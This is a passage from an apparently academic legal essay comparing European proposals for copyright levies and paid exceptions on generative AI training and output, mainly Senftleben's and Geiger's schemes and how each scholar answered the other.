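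The compromise also fits poorly with the *domaine public payant*. If the whole community of authors owns the claim because AI systems use the common stock of styles, it is hard to see why one novelist's withdrawal should affect the use of their works. A choice between payment and withdrawal makes more sense if the levy pays for training on particular works.

The most serious gap is that some authors could lose income when their publishers sign an AI licence. Senftleben would exclude the licensed works from the basic payment, and an author with a buy-out contract might receive nothing from the licence either. He says that authors could compare the licence income with the basic payment to see whether the publisher had negotiated a good deal, but this would not help them recover the lost payment. To protect such authors, the law would have to require their consent to the licence or guarantee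 them at least the amount of the basic payment.

### Drexl's levy, which does not depend on use

Josef Drexl, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, also wants AI companies to pay for output, but not as compensation for using works. Drexl (2025), in *KI-Nutzung und Kreative*, starts from the premise that copyright stops competitors from imitating a novel but encourages them to write different novels that readers may prefer. Generative AI competes in the second way, which is lawful, and could drive human authors out of the market without copying their works.

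Drexl would therefore give authors, but not publishers, a share of the revenue of commercial companies that offer or use generative AI in the country. The payment would not depend on whether the output copied anything or whether a developer had trained on a particular author's work. According to the Max Planck Society's *How journalism can survive in the age of AI*, he thinks authors whose works nobody has used deserve the money too, because they face the same competition.

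Senftleben considered combining an exception for training with a payment for distributing the finished system, which is close to the exchange in *Win-Win*, but he objects that such a payment is not an appropriate return for the freedom to use works. His own levy avoids this problem and would not require anyone to prove what a model was trained on. But it needs another justification, since other workers whom AI replaces cannot claim a share of its revenue through copyright law. Drexl answers that AI developers depend on new human works and that democracy depends on independent journalism and art. He returned to the danger for democracy in *EU Copyright Reform* (2026).

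Drexl suggests that CMOs distribute the money by increasing what they already pay authors for works in the first five years after publication. This would be simple to administer, though EU rules on CMOs would have to change because they link payments to the use of works. It would also give the most to authors who already earn the most from their CMO, so an illustrator who published less after losing commissions to AI would receive a smaller supplement despite needing it more.

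### Staats's draft rules for input and output

Robert Staats is on the managing board of VG Wort, the German collective management organisation for writers and their publishers. In *Gesetzliche Regelungsansätze bei KI-Nutzungen urheberrechtlich geschützter Werke* (2026), he gives his personal view and offers draft rules as a contribution to the debate. Under these rules, developers would pay for training, and businesses that use their systems would pay separately for output.

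For training, he wants legislators to declare that the TDM exceptions do not apply, so that developers need licences. Rightholders gain nothing by leaving their works available free of charge, so he expects most of them to opt out anyway, which would make the exceptions pointless. He would also consider requiring developers to enter into licences and making it easier for rightholders to prove that a developer used their works.

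Staats would create a new exclusive right covering AI output. Authors would control the use of anything an AI system generated with the help of their works, even if nobody could recognise those works in it. Since nobody could negotiate so many permissions, the law would also permit the use in return for a flat payment through a CMO. Businesses that use AI systems would owe this payment, possibly as a percentage of the revenue they make with the output, and private users would pay nothing. The payment would be due if developers typically train on works of the relevant kind, just as German law charges for copying devices regardless of what each owner copies.

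Staats rejects Senftleben's idea of using the money only for social and cultural funds. He argues that Dietz's proposal concerned works without copyright, whereas AI systems learn from protected works. He therefore thinks the money should go to the affected rightholders. The March 2026 version of Senftleben's scheme partly meets this objection because it pays individual creators and rightholders.

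The two proposals still differ on licensing. Under Senftleben's compromise, a creator who licenses a work for training gives up the levy. Under Staats's rules, the payment for output is due only if the developer had a licence for the training. Without one, the statutory permission does not apply, and a business that uses the output infringes the new exclusive right. This would strongly pressure developers to buy licences, but it would also make an advertising agency liable for unlicensed works in the training data of a chatbot that it did not build and cannot inspect.

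## Where the two designs differ, and how each scholar answered the other

Geiger and Senftleben agree on most of the design. In both schemes, AI companies need no permission from individual creators, the law creates the duty to pay, CMOs collect the money, and rightholders can still sue over output that copies protected parts of a work. Senftleben's 2026 article also describes versions that keep some licensing. The two scholars disagree about which event should trigger the payment.

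In June 2023, months before Geiger and Iaia circulated their proposal, Senftleben wrote that an output levy, unlike a payment based on training, would not weaken the European AI sector, according to the abstract on Infojustice. Geiger reviewed Senftleben's article for Jotwell on 18 December 2023. He praised it and asked whether a paid exception for training might be a workable alternative.

By June 2024, Geiger had developed the question into three objections to the output levy, which he set out in a long footnote to his human rights article. He argued that an input payment gives developers legal certainty, fits the European tradition of paid exceptions, and does not need the *domaine public payant*, which he doubted would win broad support. In November 2025 he repeated all three points in Munich, where Senftleben also spoke, but he now granted that the output levy has an advantage when companies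 train outside the EU.

Senftleben's replies are mostly indirect. He thanks Geiger for comments on *Win-Win* (August 2025), and in his March 2026 article he cites Geiger and Iaia only on the cost of negotiating licences. He does not go through the three objections in either text, but in both he changes the levy in ways that bear on them. There appears to be no further direct exchange between the two scholars.

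### Legal certainty

In 2024 Geiger described training as a legal grey zone, in the EU and elsewhere, and expected a long court battle in the United States that small companies would struggle to wait out. A levy on output doesn't settle whether training is legal. A start-up could pay the levy on every poem its chatbot writes and still be sued over the books it copied to train it.

This was a fair criticism of the 2023 proposal. *Win-Win* addresses it by letting developers train on all available works, and Senftleben keeps that full exemption as one of his options in 2026. But the developer's protection comes from the exemption, which is a rule about input, rather than from the levy. Senftleben has in effect adopted the permission to train from Geiger's scheme while keeping the payment at the output stage.

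His other options do less to reduce the uncertainty. Requiring training licences as well as a levy would leave it unchanged, and letting creators withdraw their works would again require developers to find out whose works they may use.

Neither scholar's exemption would fully protect a company whose model has memorised works. Senftleben infers this risk from the Munich ruling against OpenAI. Part of Geiger's advantage could disappear without any reform. If the Court of Justice adopts Szpunar's view that the TDM exception generally covers training, developers will know they can use lawfully accessible works whose rightholders have not opted out.

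### Political support

Geiger's doubts about the *domaine public payant* apply less to the newer versions of the levy, which legislators can base on the activation of parameters or on the three-step test instead. The activation right may not reassure the same critics, though, because it too would require payment for something that is now free.

The position of Creative Commons, which has long defended free access to knowledge, is a small test of Geiger's prediction. In October 2026 it proposed a levy for a general "open information ecosystem fund" but added "no remuneration right", meaning that creators would have no claim to payment. This partly confirms Geiger's prediction, but it also counts against his own scheme, which consists of such a claim.

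Geiger's argument from European tradition does little to distinguish his proposal from Senftleben's, since in his 2023 review he called Senftleben's levy "certainly compatible" with the tradition of paid exceptions. He doubted only whether its redistributive aim would suit other countries, particularly the United States.

Germany has since given the output approach some official support. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output*, describes a German position paper of 27 November that proposes moving payment from training data to AI output that competes directly with human work. Rightholders who allow unrestricted training would receive collective payments, and those who opt out would negotiate their own licences. This is close to Senftleben's March 2026 compromise. The position paper leaves open how to calculate the fee and what counts as direct competition.

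Days later, thirteen European countries led by Germany called for a revision of EU copyright rules to make AI companies pay creators, according to Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026). The call supports payment, which both scholars want, but not necessarily a charge on output. The German authors' organisation Initiative Urheberrecht has asked the Commission for payment at both the training and output stages. Still, a government the size of Germany's would probably not have proposed an output payment if it had no chance of political support.

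### Companies that train outside the EU

Copyright is territorial, so each country's law governs copying on its own territory. A payment for copying during training therefore covers a company that trains in Germany but may miss one that trains in the United States or China. *Getty Images v Stability AI* showed that the place of training can be disputed. An output levy avoids the problem because, as Senftleben points out, people can use the system in every country where the company offers it, and their prompts activate the model's parameters there.

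Geiger gave a partial answer in 2024. He argued that developers in the US would have to license everything if courts there refused to treat training as fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. European companies that owed only a statutory payment would then be better off.

The American decisions of 2025 gave this argument little support. In February, a judge in Delaware rejected fair use in a case about a legal research tool. But in June, two judges in California accepted it for training language models on books, although one of them did not extend it to copies from pirate sites.

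An example with invented figures shows how much the place of training can matter. Firm A trains its model in the United States and earns EUR 500 million a year in the EU. Firm B trains in Germany and earns EUR 20 million a year there. For simplicity, each charge is 1 per cent of EU revenue, and all that revenue comes from literary and artistic output.

| Invented example | Firm A (trains in the US) | Firm B (trains in Germany) | Total for creators |
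|---|---|---|---|
| EU revenue | EUR 500 million | EUR 20 million | – |
| Input payment, only for training in the EU | EUR 0 | EUR 200,000 | EUR 200,000 |
| Output levy | EUR 5 million | EUR 200,000 | EUR 5.2 million |
| Input payment as a condition of selling in the EU | EUR 5 million | EUR 200,000 | EUR 5.2 million |

Under an input payment limited to EU training, the small German firm, Firm B, pays, but its much larger competitor does not. Legislators would have to take 26 per cent of Firm B's revenue to raise EUR 5.2 million from it alone. Firm B would also have a good reason to move its training abroad, and creators would then receive nothing.

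The idea in the last row of the table comes from the AI Act. Under Recital 106, any provider placing a general-purpose model on the EU market should respect EU opt-outs, "regardless of the jurisdiction" where the training took place. Legislators could also make Geiger's payment due when a model is placed on the EU market, so that its provider pays for the protected works in the training set wherever the copying happened. They would need a binding article, since a recital only explains a law.

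Senftleben dislikes Recital 106. In *Win-Win* he imagines a Japanese start-up that has trained a successful manga generator in full compliance with Japanese law, but cannot enter the EU market without building another model that respects every EU opt-out. He fears Europeans would end up with fewer and weaker systems.

Most of this criticism does not apply to a payment. Without opt-outs, the start-up would have to pay, but it would not have to build a second model. It could still object that the EU was charging it for copying that Japan allows for free, and a CMO would need some way to find out what the start-up had copied.

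Others have made similar proposals. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a discussion paper of 10 November, proposes a collective payment tied to training and based on both copyright and market-access law. According to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*, the head of the French developer Mistral wants a revenue-based levy on all commercial providers that market or operate models in Europe, including American and Chinese ones. The money would go to a European fund for new content and the cultural sector. In a March 2026 vote, the European Parliament also called for EU copyright law to apply to every generative AI service operating in the EU, wherever its provider is based, according to Sacem Luxembourg's *Generative AI & Copyright* (2026).

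So the territorial objection defeats an input payment that covers only training in the EU, but not every input payment. The duty to pay could instead arise when a company sells a model in the EU, with the amount based on what it earns there. That change would bring the two schemes very close together, since Firms A and B would owe the same under either.

The schemes would still treat some products differently. A company that trains on protected scientific articles and sells only numerical forecasts would owe Geiger's payment because it used the articles, but not Senftleben's levy, because the forecasts are not literary or artistic.

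### National or European legislation

Geiger's scheme would have to be introduced at EU level, because Article 4 of the CDSM Directive guarantees the opt-out and a single member state cannot abolish it. Senftleben argues that national legislators are free to regulate output, including payment for it, because the EU has so far made rules only for input. If he is right, Germany could introduce a levy without waiting for EU legislation.

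A national legislature could introduce only the levy, however. The training exemption that Senftleben offers developers in return would also override Article 4, so it needs EU legislation too. Under a purely national levy, companies would pay without gaining any certainty about training, which was Geiger's first objection. National legislators would also have to respect the freedom to provide services. In Szpunar's opinion, parts of the Belgian streaming law raised problems under that freedom.

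Several national levies would mean several tariffs, and Geiger counts an EU-wide approach among the advantages of his scheme. Senftleben answers a similar worry in *Win-Win* by arguing that a company that earns money in several countries can be expected to pay authors in all of them. That is reasonable for Firm A, but the paperwork would be a greater burden for Firm B.

The Commission could still choose the European route. It consulted on copyright, including the use of protected content in AI, between 29 September and 3 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

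### Regular income, recipients and the power to refuse

In Munich, Senftleben argued that payments for training may arrive irregularly, unlike income from an output levy, because they depend on when companies train. He was criticising licences, but his argument also applies to a statutory payment due once per training run. It does not apply to an annual share of revenue, which Geiger and Iaia seem to have in mind, so the regularity of income depends more on how the payment is set than on whether training or output triggers it.

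The two scholars now disagree about who should receive the money. Geiger would pay only human creators. Senftleben's 2023 plan also concentrated on them, but since Munich he has included other rightholders. If publishers and producers received half of the EUR 5.2 million in the example, creators would get the other EUR 2.6 million. But companies that expect a share are less likely to fight the law.

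*AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a further paper from Senftleben's institute. The paper examines AI levies under the UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, one of the treaties on which Geiger bases his argument.

A novelist who wants nothing to do with AI would care more about the power to refuse the use of her work than about any of this. Senftleben's March 2026 compromise would let her keep that power, the exchange in *Win-Win* would remove it, and Geiger's scheme would let her object only on narrow moral grounds.

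Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* objects that statutory schemes such as Geiger and Iaia's remove the power to refuse a licence, and says they risk reducing an author's freedom to a mere claim for money. Under mandatory collective management without a statutory licence, a collective management organisation could at least refuse on its members' behalf. Senftleben's compromise meets this objection better than Geiger's scheme does, but provides somewhat less legal certainty.

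### The three-step test

International treaties and EU law allow an exception to copyright only if it covers certain special cases, does not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and does not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder's legitimate interests. Geiger's scheme and the exemption in *Win-Win* must pass this test because they remove the rightholder's power to refuse permission. A levy on its own does not have to pass it, because it only adds a claim to payment.

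Both scholars think payment helps an exception pass the three-step test, but at different steps. Geiger said in Munich that, if the test is read in a way that respects human rights, a right to payment helps avoid a conflict with normal exploitation, which the second step prohibits. He cited a 2008 declaration by copyright scholars in support. Senftleben considers payment only at the third step, where it can reduce an unreasonable prejudice to a reasonable one.

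The difference matters because, on the traditional view, payment cannot justify an exception that fails the second step. The 2026 Kluwer Copyright Blog post *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room* quotes an official guide to the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, under which such a use "is not permitted at all". If that view is correct, Geiger's payment cannot cure a conflict at that step, and both scholars must show that there is none.

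Senftleben tried to show this in *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?*, published on the Kluwer Copyright Blog on 1 October 2025. He argued that if AI output copies protected expression, the rightholder can sue and does not need the test. If the output imitates only a style, it takes nothing that the author had a right to sell, so it cannot conflict with the normal exploitation of the work. Such imitation may still harm the author unreasonably. Legislators can address that harm through a payment at either the training or the output stage, so this argument supports Geiger's scheme as much as Senftleben's own.

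He finds precedents for the cure in the 1967 conference that adopted the test and in a 1999 ruling of Germany's Federal Court of Justice on a service that sent out copies. He also suggests that judges could derive a claim to payment for AI output from the test without a new law. That seems optimistic, since a court would also have to set the tariff and decide who collects the money and who receives it.

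His opponents rely partly on *Kadrey v Meta*, one of the two Californian fair use decisions. A group of authors had sued Meta for training its models on their books. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on 25 June 2025, largely because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm. But he wrote that "indirect substitution is still substitution" and took seriously a theory of "market dilution", under which a model can produce so many competing works that people buy fewer human ones, even if it copies none of them.

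Judge William Alsup had decided *Bartz v Anthropic* two days earlier, and Chhabria criticised him for overlooking this effect. According to *Training on Trial* (2026), the two judges also disagreed about pirated books. Alsup held that Anthropic's use of them infringed copyright, but Chhabria did not treat the source of the books as decisive.

*Kadrey* cannot settle the European dispute. An American judge weighs market harm together with the other fair use factors, so Chhabria did not have to decide whether dilution counts as a conflict with normal exploitation or as unreasonable prejudice. Senftleben accepts that dilution harms authors but denies that it conflicts with normal exploitation. He warns that if it did, legislators could not adopt any paid exception, leaving only licensing, and authors without a licensing deal would get nothing.

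Senftleben lists Eleonora Rosati among those who think that the TDM exceptions fail the three-step test, along with Tim Dornis and Nicola Lucchi, who wrote a joint article in 2025. Rosati answered him in *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI*, published on The IPKat on 13 October 2025. She argues that normal exploitation includes markets that are still emerging, as a World Trade Organization panel held in a dispute involving the United States. Publishers, record companies and some CMOs already license works for AI training, so an exception that lets developers avoid those licences competes with that market.

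Senftleben's point about style does not answer Rosati, who is concerned with fees for the training itself. A better reply is that companies buy licences partly because the law may require permission, so a licensing market cannot by itself prove that the law must keep requiring it. Otherwise legislators could hardly ever create an exception for a use that somebody had begun to license. Rosati's argument is strongest for large catalogues, which developers do license, and weakest for scattered works that nobody will negotiate over.

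She also doubts that payment remedies the harm at the third step. Copyright gives authors control as well as income, and she suspects that rightholders who cannot refuse permission will negotiate poor tariffs. A rate set by law or by an independent body would ease the concern about tariffs but would not restore authors' control.

Senftleben offers another defence in *Text and Data Mining, Generative AI, and the Copyright Three-Step Test* (2026). He doubts that the international test applies to TDM copies, and adds that an opt-out removes the risk of a conflict from the outset. The 2026 blog post rejects the opt-out argument because opt-outs are hard to use and easy to ignore. Even if Senftleben is right, Geiger cannot use that argument, because he would abolish the opt-out, and it does not support the exchange in *Win-Win* either. It fits the March 2026 compromise much better, because creators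 could withdraw.

For most commercial training, the same post would accept an exception combined with a levy based on verifiable market impact. It would require the author's permission where AI output replaces human works on a large scale in a particular market, as when Amazon restricted self-publishing because of a flood of AI-generated books. The market-impact condition suits Senftleben's scheme better than Geiger's, since Geiger wants to pay creators whether or not anyone can show harm.
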